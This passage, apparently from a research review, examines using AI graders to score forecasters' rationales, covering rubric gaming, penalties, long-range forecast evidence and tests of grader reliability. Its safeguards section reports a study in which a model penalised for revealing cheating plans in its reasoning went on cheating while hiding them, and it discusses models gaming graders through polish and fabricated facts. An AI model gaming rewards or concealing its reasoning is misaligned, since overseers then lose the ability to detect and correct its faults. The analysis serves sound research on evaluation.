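SEIPH scores measure how good a segment looks against fifteen criteria, not how much it improved the expected score, so they are not ideal grades in this sense. The researchers show that imperfect grades can still be better than outcomes if their errors are small enough, but don't measure the errors in SEIPH scores.

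The kind of error matters as much as its size. Luck in outcomes averages out over many questions, while a consistent bias in grades does not. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much a certain habit improves forecasts. Each outcome gives an estimate that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 10. Each grade gives an estimate with a standard deviation of only 1, but it is always 0.5 too high on average. After n questions, the expected squared errors are

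outcomes: 100/n

grades: 0.25 + 1/n

Grades give a better estimate than outcomes when there are fewer than 396 questions. Above that number, outcomes are better by a growing margin. The numbers are invented, but the pattern suggests that grades are most useful when outcomes are scarce.

Using many criteria doesn't solve this problem. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that averaging scores across several criteria shrinks independent errors. With fifteen equally weighted criteria, as in SEIPH, the standard deviation of these errors falls to about a quarter of its value for a single criterion. But Bhattarai and colleagues note that errors shared across criteria do not average away. A grader that scores fluent text too highly will probably do so on most of the fifteen criteria.

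Bhattarai and colleagues also found some encouraging evidence outside forecasting. They trained a small version of Llama 3.1 to answer questions based on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model answered without seeing the relevant passage, which the grader could see. Training also improved the model's scores on four tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning that didn't come from those documents. Those tests have known answers, so the model had learned more than how to score well with its grader.

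The grader in that experiment had something close to an answer key, which no grader has for a future event. But a forecasting grader that received the full text of each source a rationale cites could check the factual claims against those sources. It would still have to judge what the facts imply about the future.

Developers don't have to choose between grades and outcomes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that outcomes alone make too simple a reward, because a model can earn it without learning to reason properly. They propose adding auxiliary reward signals. A grade for reasoning could be one of these:

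reward = −(forecast − outcome)² + λ × grade

The number λ sets how much the grade counts. In the simple model of skill and presentation, suppose outcomes give skill an extra weight of 1. If λ is 1, presentation improves about 7 times as much as skill, compared with 32 times when the grade is the only reward. If λ is 0.1, they improve about equally. A small λ therefore limits gaming, but it also limits how much forecasters can learn from the grade.

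### Echo: choosing a rubric by its record

In 2026, UniPat, a company that develops forecasting models, released Echo, a system that uses outcomes to choose a grading rubric. It then trains a model on the rubric's grades without waiting for new outcomes. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, language models propose criteria for good reasoning, and a grader scores several forecasting models on each criterion from 1 to 5. The system then revises the criteria to bring the ranking by grades closer to the ranking by accuracy. It does this separately for each subject. UniPat reports that the best rubric for politics has 20 dimensions.

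This is better than assuming that a sensible-looking rubric works, but a search can find a rubric that matches accuracy only by chance. The company's public leaderboard covers 12 models. If the search ranked only those 12, a rubric with no real link to accuracy would usually have a rank correlation with it between −0.3 and 0.3, but the best of 100 such rubrics would reach about 0.7. The chosen rubric therefore needs another test, on models and questions that the search didn't use.

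The search finds criteria that separate good forecasters from bad ones among models not trained on those criteria. A model trained on them may learn to meet them without forecasting better, so the correlation between meeting the criteria and forecasting well needs to be checked again after training.

The published results for EchoZ-1.0, the trained model, don't settle this. Machine Heart reports that it led the leaderboard in March 2026 with an Elo rating of 1034.2, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1032.2. On the usual Elo scale, a 2-point gap means winning about 50.3% of head-to-head comparisons. The article gives no result for the same model trained without the rubric. EchoZ-1.0 also splits each question among several agents when forecasting, which could explain some of its performance.

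EchoZ-1.0 had better Brier scores than human traders on 63.2% of comparisons in politics, but a forecaster can win most comparisons and still have a worse average score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated market gives each of a series of events a 63% chance, and a model gives each a 68% chance. The model is closer to the outcome 63% of the time, yet its average Brier score is 0.0025 worse, because it loses more on the other 37% than it gains on the 63%. Comparing average Brier scores would be more informative.

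### Safeguards

In the simple model, a safeguard can work by making the grade depend more on skill, by making it harder to improve presentation without improving substance, or by taking forecast outcomes into account. The table shows how each would change the result.

| Change to the grading scheme | Improvement in presentation for each unit of skill |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Weight of 0.6 on skill and 0.8 on presentation | 13 |
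| Outcomes added, with an extra weight of 1 on skill | 7 |
| Presentation as costly to improve as skill | 3 |

Doubling a rubric's weight on skill would be a large achievement, but forecasters would still improve their presentation 13 times as much as their skill. Making empty presentation harder to produce helps more, because it removes the tenfold difference in effort that caused most of the problem.

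A developer can train a model with one grader and test it with another that is kept out of training, uses a different rubric and comes from a different model family. If the first grader's scores rise by a full point and the second's barely change, the model has probably learned the first grader's quirks. If both scores rise, the rationales may still be no better, since both graders may give higher scores to fluent machine prose. The second grader also loses its independence if developers use it to choose among many versions of the model. This selection does less harm than training on the grader, as the earlier calculation shows, but the chosen version's grade will still be too high.

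In human tournaments, organisers can keep part of the scoring secret. In the ACE accountability experiment, forecasters knew in general how the process score worked, but not which habits counted or how the formula combined them. The process group still came last, so secrecy didn't solve the problem. The organisers also sent those forecasters examples of highly rated rationales, which may have taught them what readers liked.

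**Regular checks against resolved questions** are the most trustworthy safeguard, but they need a lot of questions. If the difference in Brier score between two versions of a model has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, detecting an average difference of 0.02 takes about 400 independent questions. Each check should use new questions, because developers who keep adjusting a model to do well on the same questions will overfit it to them.

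A check should cover both accuracy and the correlation between grades and accuracy. If all forecasters polish their prose equally, the correlation can stay as high as before even though the forecasts have hardly improved. A fall in the correlation is also slow to detect, because even if skill could be measured perfectly, detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.19 would take about 600 forecasters before the change and 600 after it.

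**Hard penalties for checkable faults.** SEIPH's reward of −1 is a good example. Suppose an honest segment would earn U, and an invented fact would add d to the score if the grader missed it. If the grader catches the invention with probability q, the expected reward for including it is

(1 − q)(U + d) − q

This is more than U only if q is less than d/(1 + U + d). With U at 0.7 and d at 0.1, fabrication raises the expected score only if the grader catches less than 6% of it, so even a mediocre fact-checker would make honesty the better policy. If the penalty were only 0.1 points, the grader would have to catch half of all fabrications.

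Heavy penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If a grader sometimes mistakes a true but obscure fact for an invention, a model will learn to avoid obscure facts, and its rationales may become vaguer. Giving the grader the original sources would reduce these mistakes. Penalties don't deter faults that nobody can check, such as leaving out inconvenient evidence or giving real evidence too much weight.

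Penalising a model for what it writes rather than what it does can also teach it to hide its faults. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It often revealed its plans to cheat in its written reasoning, so they used another model to detect those plans and penalised the first model for them. With enough training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A forecasting model could similarly learn to leave a bad reason out of its rationale while still relying on it, and graders would then lose the evidence they had used to find the fault.

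## Does evidence from short-range questions carry over to long-range ones?

Nobody knows whether the link between grades and accuracy holds for long-range questions, because researchers have tested it only on questions that resolve quickly. ACE questions stayed open for weeks or months. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The median horizon in WorldReasoner was 86 days. A forecast made now about the start of 2050 has a horizon of about 23 years, nearly 100 times the WorldReasoner median.

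Good rationales correlate with short-range skill, and short-range skill presumably correlates with long-range skill. Even if both correlations hold, it doesn't follow that good rationales correlate with long-range skill.

### Why two correlations don't make a chain

Suppose grades have a correlation of 0.5 with short-range skill, and short-range skill has a correlation of 0.5 with long-range skill. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but that is only one of many possible answers. If the two known correlations are a and b, the correlation between grades and long-range skill can be anywhere in the range

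ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With both at 0.5, this is 0.25 ± 0.75, or anything from −0.5 to 1.

Grades that correlate positively with short-range skill could correlate negatively with long-range skill. For example, short-range skill might be the sum of two traits, discipline and imagination, which vary equally from person to person. If disciplined people tend to be less imaginative, so that the traits have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, each trait will have a correlation of 0.5 with short-range skill. If graders then reward only discipline, and long-range questions require only imagination, people with higher grades will tend to do better on questions about next month but worse on questions about 2050. Alternatively, grades and long-range skill might both depend only on the same trait, in which case their correlation would be 1.

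The exact value depends on how grades relate to long-range skill among people with the same short-range skill. If that correlation is p, the overall correlation is

ab + p√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The correlation is 0.25 only if p is zero, meaning that grades add no information about long-range skill once short-range skill is known. In that case, grades could still help to assess newcomers, whose short-range skill is not yet known. The correlation rises to 0.40 if p is 0.2 and falls to zero if p is −0.33.

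Stronger correlations narrow the range, but they guarantee a positive correlation only if a² + b² is greater than 1. The EQM composite had a correlation of 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy in ACE, so the correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy would have to exceed 0.86. Even between adjacent ACE seasons, with similar questions a year apart, forecasters' accuracy had an average correlation of only 0.70. Luck lowers the measured correlations, so the correlations with true skill would be higher. Still, determining whether the composite predicts long-range accuracy requires evidence from long-range questions.

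### Why the link might hold

Much of what graders reward has little to do with the horizon. To predict whether a government will fall, a forecaster needs to know how often governments fall, whether the period is six months or 25 years. Considering rival explanations should help with both questions. Overconfidence is just as harmful on a question about 2050 as on one about next month.

The grades are also best at identifying weak forecasts, and many weaknesses don't depend on how far ahead a question looks. For example, a rationale that contradicts its own probability is a bad sign on any question. Graders' ability to spot weak forecasts therefore seems more likely to carry over to long-range questions than their ability to pick out the best forecaster of events in the 2040s.

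Some kinds of careful reasoning may even matter more over long periods. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

People often make mistakes when they convert a yearly risk into a risk for the whole century. If the yearly risk is 1%, some add up the years and get 100%, while others give 1% for the century as well. A grader can spot either mistake without waiting for the outcome.

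Tetlock and colleagues looked for such mistakes in forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They calculated what each person's 5-year probability implied for the longer periods. The actual forecasts differed by an average of 0.08 from the compounding formula and 0.10 from simple addition. Most people who gave a 5-year probability of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. Specialists in nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, came closest to the compounding formula and also forecast proliferation more accurately than other people.

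This supports the idea that sound reasoning and long-range accuracy go together, but the specialists also knew more about nuclear weapons, which could explain both results. The formula assumes the risk stays constant. A forecaster who expects the risk to grow should depart from the formula and explain why.

### Why the link might break

Most institutions and technologies stay much the same over a few months, so a forecaster can do well by expecting little change. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says it won't happen will be right 98% of the time over one year, but only about 60% over 25 years. A rationale that explains why nothing will happen soon may deserve a high grade on a short-range question, yet the same reasoning can be a poor guide to 2050. Long-range questions often depend on whether a whole system will change, such as an alliance, an economy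 or a form of government.

On long-range questions, forecasters also disagree more about which past cases are relevant. For a missile launch, they can count earlier launches. For the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, one forecaster might compare AI with earlier technologies, which humanity has survived, and another with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often harmed its rivals. A rubric that gives credit for using a comparison class would treat both forecasters alike. Judging which comparison is better is harder, and past tournaments offer little help with that.

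Other items on the EQM list reflect how short-range tournaments work. Karvetski and colleagues drew the alignment and discipline family mainly from tournament mechanics, scoring and training. That family includes Timing, Updating, Conditions to Update and Resolution Criteria Deep Dive. Someone who writes a single rationale about 2050 has no earlier forecast to update and no approaching deadline to discuss.

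Graders may also reward agreement with prevailing opinion, because they can only judge whether an argument is plausible by what people believe now. This does little harm on questions that resolve within a few months, since current beliefs rarely go out of date that quickly. But the most accurate rationale for a forecast decades ahead may sound eccentric to nearly everyone who reads it today.

Tetlock and colleagues give an example of how much forecasters' scores can depend on the course of history. In 1997, they asked people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists put the chance at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25 years, while other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists had the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had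 broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists did worse, with 0.85 against 0.73.

A grader who deferred to the specialists would have looked wise in the first history and foolish in the second, although the rationales would have been the same in both. The rescoring shows how little we can learn from one run of history about judgments of rare disasters. It doesn't show that the specialists were wrong, because anyone who gives a low probability to an event will score badly if it happens.

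The same researchers suggest there may be a trade-off between short-range and long-range accuracy. The best forecasters in their data stayed closest to the compounding formula, which assumes a steady risk, so a sudden surge of events would have reduced their accuracy most. If graders reward habits that work well in calm periods, p could be negative, and the grades would be less useful over decades than simple multiplication suggests.

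### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Grades of rationales can predict skill at forecasting decades ahead only if some people have that skill. Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more to find out whether anyone does, but found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, Open Philanthropy found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older.

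Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities, so it is impossible to tell a forecaster who was 90% sure from one who was 55% sure. Most also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, so a forecaster could build a good record by predicting the obvious. Open Philanthropy commissioned another study, with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts that could be checked, but had trouble learning from it too, partly for the same reasons. These collections would also be a poor test of rationale grades, because the grades have to be compared with a reliable measure of accuracy.

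In March 2023, Open Philanthropy added a note pointing to the study by Tetlock and colleagues, which avoids several of these problems. The study's forecasters gave probabilities for clearly defined events, such as a country declaring that it had nuclear weapons, confirmed by at least one test explosion. They also forecast whether countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well.

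| Topic | Events within 25 years | Specialists' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 of 42 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 9 of 40 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The Brier scores are averages over all three horizons. On proliferation, the specialists were clearly better than the other forecasters, who were also highly educated. At 25 years, the specialists scored about 0.05, while someone who gave every country a zero chance would have scored 0.12. On border changes, the specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with the horizon about 2.5 times as fast as they did on proliferation. The researchers extended the trend beyond their data and estimated that after about 50 years, forecasts of border changes would be no better than answering 50% to every question.

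So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which is more than many sceptics thought possible. But the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. They also had to give probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to enter zero.

The study is also weaker evidence about very long horizons than its 25-year span suggests. The five proliferation events were tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, with Pakistan and North Korea counted twice because people made forecasts in two different years. All but North Korea's 2006 test, measured from 1988, came within ten years of the forecast. The horizons also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 tests made "yes" the right answer to the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year questions that people had answered in 1997. Anyone who expected those tests would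 have scored well at all three horizons, so part of the agreement between short-range and long-range accuracy resulted from the overlap between the questions.

Knowing the subject helped forecasters on questions about proliferation, but comparable knowledge didn't help on questions about borders. Karvetski and colleagues made their patterns independent of topic so that graders could use them on any question. A grader using such a general rubric can see that a forecaster claims expertise, but can't tell from the rubric whether expertise in that subject helps with forecasting decades ahead.

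### Skilled forecasters who read each other's reasoning

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how capable people judge long-range arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, and the rest were mostly experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast both events over the next few years and risks to humanity up to 2100.

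According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts first forecast alone and then joined separate online groups. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group so that members could debate and revise their forecasts. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For longer horizons, they tried bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted others' forecasts.

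The experts and superforecasters stayed far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

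The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they ran little risk of soon being embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

This suggests that good long-range reasoning is hard to recognise. These readers were skilled, had months to read and could earn money for judging well, yet the arguments that convinced one side mostly failed to convince the other. A superforecaster and an AI expert might well give the same rationale about 2100 different grades, and there would be no outcome to show whose grade was better.

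The result doesn't prove that they would, because a reader can admire an argument without changing their forecast. It may also reflect how closely people read. In comments on the announcement, one participant said that others' notes often seemed hastily written and that feedback usually took more than a week. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. The groups also differed in background, as about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk is a common concern in that community.

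### What the first resolved questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, adds that individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

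Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

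The experts' short-range record on AI doesn't necessarily justify more trust in their long-range fears about it, because they may have expected rapid technical change in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

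The most important result here is that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about 2100 than the others.

These are correlations with beliefs, not with long-range accuracy, which nobody can measure yet. But they limit what long-range scores can eventually show. If people with good short-range records gave much the same range of probabilities as everyone else on a question, they will score about as well as everyone else, however it resolves. Their records don't help us decide between a 1% and a 6% chance of extinction.

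In the 1997 nuclear forecasts, proliferation specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters over 25 years, but the two groups' forecasts for longer periods were almost identical. The specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100 years, compared with 30% and 42% for the others. Knowing which group was more accurate therefore doesn't narrow the uncertainty about 2047 or 2097.

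There could still be a modest relationship despite the near-zero correlations. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a true correlation below 0.15 could easily go undetected. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, especially when several concern the same surge in AI. The participants were all fairly able, so their skill varied less, which tends to weaken correlations. The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050 as the answers become known.

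### The case for judging explanations anyway

Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 that tournaments on existential risk should judge explanations even though long-range accuracy is hard to measure. A policymaker can't learn from a probability alone what is driving the risk or which warning signs to watch for.

In the contests they proposed, a rationale that moves a reader's forecast from p to q earns

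(p − outcome)² − (q − outcome)²

averaged over all its readers. Suppose a reader moves from 30% to 50%. The rationale earns 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 if the event happens, and 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 if it doesn't. A persuasive but misleading rationale therefore loses points. The drawback is that this formula requires an outcome, so for a question about 2050 it has the same problem as the Brier score.

Their main substitute for outcomes is to have teams predict each other's judgments. This avoids the wait, but they acknowledge that teams may agree because of a shared misconception. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. They may have had better judgment in general or just been closer to received opinion.

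Another substitute is to connect the distant question to nearer ones. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of conditional forecasts, using illustrative numbers. The first branch is whether AI passes a demanding test of software engineering by 2030. The chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI passes and 10% if it doesn't. Later branches lead to the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. A rationale built this way contains claims that people can check in 2030, long before the final question resolves.

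Short-range results can show who reasons better about the distant future only if people who disagree about the distant future also disagree about the near future. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI mostly agreed about the near future. A passage from the institute's full report, quoted in the discussion of its announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between them on 45 shorter-run indicators. They disagreed mainly about what would happen later, so most of the near-term results were unlikely to show which side had reasoned better.

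Karger and colleagues also make a more modest case that doesn't depend on seeing decades ahead. They expect the most useful people to be those who update quickly on short-range evidence and help governments adjust in time, rather than those with a long view. They think even gains limited to the next one to five years would be very valuable. Grades would then need to track forecasting skill over only a few years, a much smaller extrapolation. But skill over that range would not help with a danger that gives little warning, or one that governments have to start preparing for decades in advance.

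### Has anyone graded old rationales?

The most direct test would be to grade decades-old rationales without regard to what happened, then compare the grades with the forecasts' accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues did not do this with the forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Open Philanthropy's review describes no such study, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its resolved questions reports no grades for the rationales. If anyone has run this test, it is not part of the main evidence on long-range forecasting.

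The closest thing to evidence from long-range questions is a single 1997 rationale that Tetlock and colleagues quote and call prescient. The forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The forecaster also explained why sanctions would fail in those regions and admitted uncertainty about the Middle East.

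The rationale reads very well now, but the researchers chose it after they knew the outcomes. An equally confident rationale about Iraq or Libya might have read just as well in 1997. It is also unclear how the chosen rationale would score on the EQMs. The forecaster gives specific causes and a timescale, but no figure for how often countries with nuclear programmes go on to test a weapon, so a grader might mark it down for Inside View.

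Grading such old rationales fairly would be difficult because the outcomes are already known. GPT-4o's training data covers the South Asian tests of 1998, and most human experts remember them. Removing the countries' names would hide the outcome, but it would also remove much of the evidence a grader needs to assess.

The rationales from the 2022 tournament are more promising. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so it could not have learned in training how the questions about 2024 turned out. Grading the rationales for those questions would extend the evidence from months to about two years. The questions that resolve in 2030 will extend it to about eight years, still only a third of the horizon of a forecast made now for 2050.

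## What can the grades be used for, and how should a grading scheme be tested first?

An organiser can use grades to screen out weak forecasts, to weight forecasts in a crowd average, or to find the best forecasters. The evidence is strongest for screening, which only requires that forecasts with low grades tend to be less accurate.

Suppose an organiser drops the third of forecasters with the lowest average grades. If grades and accuracy follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.51, as in ACE, about 55% of those dropped will be in the least accurate third and 14% in the most accurate third. If the organiser drops single forecasts instead, with a correlation of 0.19, the figures are 41% and 26%. A random cut would give 33% for both. Real results would probably be somewhat better, because the grades are most informative at the bottom of the scale. Still, a low grade on one rationale justifies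 reviewing the forecast but not discarding it.

Grades are less useful for finding the best forecasters, and language models seem to have trouble with a similar task. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a machine forecasting system, a model tried to pick the best of ten machine forecasts for each question. Its choices had an average Brier score of 0.1191, barely better than the 0.1199 for choosing at random. Another version of the system searched for evidence to settle disagreements among the ten forecasts. It scored 0.1125, although some of that gain came from averaging, which it used when it wasn't confident in its revision.

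### Using grades to improve a crowd forecast

In the second of their four studies, Karvetski and colleagues tested whether grades can improve a crowd's forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each ACE question that attracted thirty within two weeks of opening. They tried ranking each forecast by the grade of its rationale, the forecaster's average grade over the season, the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season, and several simpler measures. They then took the mean or median of all thirty forecasts, the top twenty or the top ten.

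Ranking by past accuracy or by average grade gave the clearest improvements. Ranking by the individual rationale's grade improved accuracy little, even though that grade had been the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy. The median of all thirty forecasts was generally more accurate than the mean and harder to improve on.

Suppose 27 people give an event a 10% chance, three give it 90%, and it doesn't happen. The mean is 18%, with a Brier score of 0.032, and the median is 10%, with a score of 0.01. If the grades identify the three bad forecasts and the organiser removes them, the mean falls to 10% but the median stays the same. Single-rationale grades are mainly useful for identifying forecasts like these, which already have little effect on the median. A forecaster's average grade is less noisy and also provides some information about forecasters in the middle and upper part of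 the scale, so removing those with low averages can improve the group that remains.

Removing forecasts also has a cost, because averaging cancels out individual errors. If each forecast's error has a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average of n forecasts has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If ρ is 0.3, cutting the crowd from thirty to ten raises this from 0.32 to 0.37, or about 14%. The ten chosen forecasts have to be good enough to make up for the increase.

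The test slightly favoured the average grades because Karvetski and colleagues calculated them from the whole current season, including rationales written after the forecasts in question. An organiser working in real time would have fewer rationales to average, especially early in the season. The researchers tested only keeping or dropping forecasts. Keeping everyone but giving better-graded forecasters somewhat more weight might lose less.

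When forecasts from several language models are combined, variety among the models may matter more than how good each one is. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) combined several models' forecasts on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The best combinations beat every individual model, and the gain came from differences in the models' errors, not from giving the better models more weight. If a grader prefers one style of reasoning, choosing models by their grades could produce a group that all make the same mistakes.

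### Four tests of a grading scheme

Before using a grading scheme on unresolved questions, researchers can change a rationale in a known way and see whether the grade responds as it should.

| Test | What should happen | What a failure would show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a known flaw into a good rationale | The grade falls | The grader misses errors of substance | Run on other kinds of text; a proposal for forecasting rationales |
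| Attach the same argument to a different probability | The grade falls if the number no longer fits, but scores for the argument itself stay the same | The grader ignores the number, or lets it colour its view of the argument | A proposal |
| Pair a rationale with the wrong question | The grade falls sharply | The grader rewards text that would suit almost any question | Run on one model's forecasts of number series; a proposal for event forecasts |
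| Write equally polished arguments for opposite conclusions | The grade follows the evidence | The grader rewards presentation, or its own opinion | Similar tests run on legal arguments; a proposal for forecasting |

All of these tests can be run without outcomes, although the last is more informative with them. Researchers could therefore run them on rationales for forecasts about 2050. The tests also need few rationales. If a flaw lowers grades by half a standard deviation, about 35 pairs of rationales give an 80% chance of detecting it.

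For the flaw test, a researcher might change "5 of 50 past governments fell, so 10%" to "5 of 50 past governments fell, so 20%", or count one news report twice because two newspapers carried it. The flawed version should be about as long and fluent as the original. No pattern on the EQM list obviously covers whether a stated fact is true, so an invented statistic might raise a rationale's Fact Based score.

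Graders have sometimes done badly on tests like this. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model wrote pairs of chatbot answers, one meant to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. The grader's verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of 493 pairs, stayed the same in 39.6%, and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and stronger graders would probably do better.

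The test also needs harmless edits for comparison. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes tests that include paraphrases and layout changes, which shouldn't affect a grade. If a paraphrase lowers the grade as much as a serious error does, the grader is reacting to the editing.

Changing the probability would help show how much GPT-4o's EQM scores depend on seeing the forecast, which is an open question. If a researcher changed the 2% in the North Korean talks example to 60% and left the rationale unchanged, the score for Forecast and Rationale Align should fall, but the scores for Timing and Fact Based should not. If those two scores also fell, GPT-4o would be basing them partly on the probability.

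Real forecasters sometimes produce such pairs. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a small forecasting model questions with news articles, then removed one article at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the model's probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it usually did when the model answered the same prompt again. A grader who saw only the text would have had little reason to grade the two forecasts differently. The 23% may be too high, because the researchers averaged only three runs per prompt and some of the shifts were probably due to chance. They also measured changes in wording, which can miss a small but important edit.

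Of these tests, researchers have come closest to running the wrong-question test on forecasts. Zhang and colleagues paired reasoning with another case's output, and also had GPT-5.4 compare their model's reasoning with a reference explanation. For forecasts, the average score was only about one point higher with the right reference (3.18 out of 5) than with one from a different case (2.17). A harder version would pair a rationale with a different question on the same subject, such as a rationale about North Korean talks with a question about a North Korean missile test.

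Many EQM scores might not fall even when a rationale obviously answers the wrong question, since any statistics it cites are still there. A scheme that fails for this reason could check relevance separately and give the lowest grade to any rationale that doesn't pass.

For the last test, a researcher would have skilled writers, or a language model, argue for 80% and for 20% on the same question, with equal length and polish. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) did something similar in law. It had competing advocates argue for opposite conclusions before a model judge, and measured how much the quality of the advocate affected the decision. Tests with images also give reason for concern. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and found that an ordinary plausible explanation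 shifted models' judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

Equal grades for both sides may be correct, because the evidence may be balanced. Researchers can test the grades on questions that have already resolved. If the side closer to the outcome gets the better grade no more often than chance over many questions, the grades don't help readers decide which conclusion to believe. If it gets the better grade more often than chance, the researcher should check whether the grader just prefers the side it already agrees with. In that case, asking the grader for its own forecast would be simpler, and grades on questions about 2050 would mostly reflect the grader's opinion.

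### How many forecasts does a test need?

A scheme that passes these tests still has to predict accuracy on resolved questions. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasts needed to detect a correlation of r is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation. For r = 0.16, the correlation between EQM grades and single forecasts in Team Dynamics, z is 0.161 and n is about 300. For forecasters, the correlation was 0.46, so about 35 people are enough, but each has to write at least ten rationales.

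Three hundred people answering one question would not do, because they would all share the same outcome. Suppose there are k forecasts on each question, and let ρ be the correlation between what any two of them contribute to the overall result. The number needed is then larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 30 forecasts per question and ρ at 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so the researcher needs about 1,200 forecasts across 40 questions. Collecting more forecasts per question helps very little, since the test would still need about 30 questions even with thousands of forecasts on each.

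The value of ρ is a guess, but its effect can be large. If ρ were 0.1, the 42,809 forecasts on 24 questions in Team Dynamics would carry only as much information as about 240 independent ones. A researcher can allow for this without knowing ρ by drawing random samples of whole questions, with all their forecasts, and measuring how much the correlation varies between samples. Sarfati and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals this way.

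### The Martingale Score

Another check uses how forecasters change their minds. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that rational people should not be able to predict which way they will revise a forecast. Someone who says 70% today but expects to say 80% next week should say 80% now.

Evidence can still move a forecast a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and is waiting for a poll. A good poll would raise the forecast to 80% and a bad one would lower it to 30%. For the 60% to be rational, the chance of a good poll has to be 60%, because

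0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

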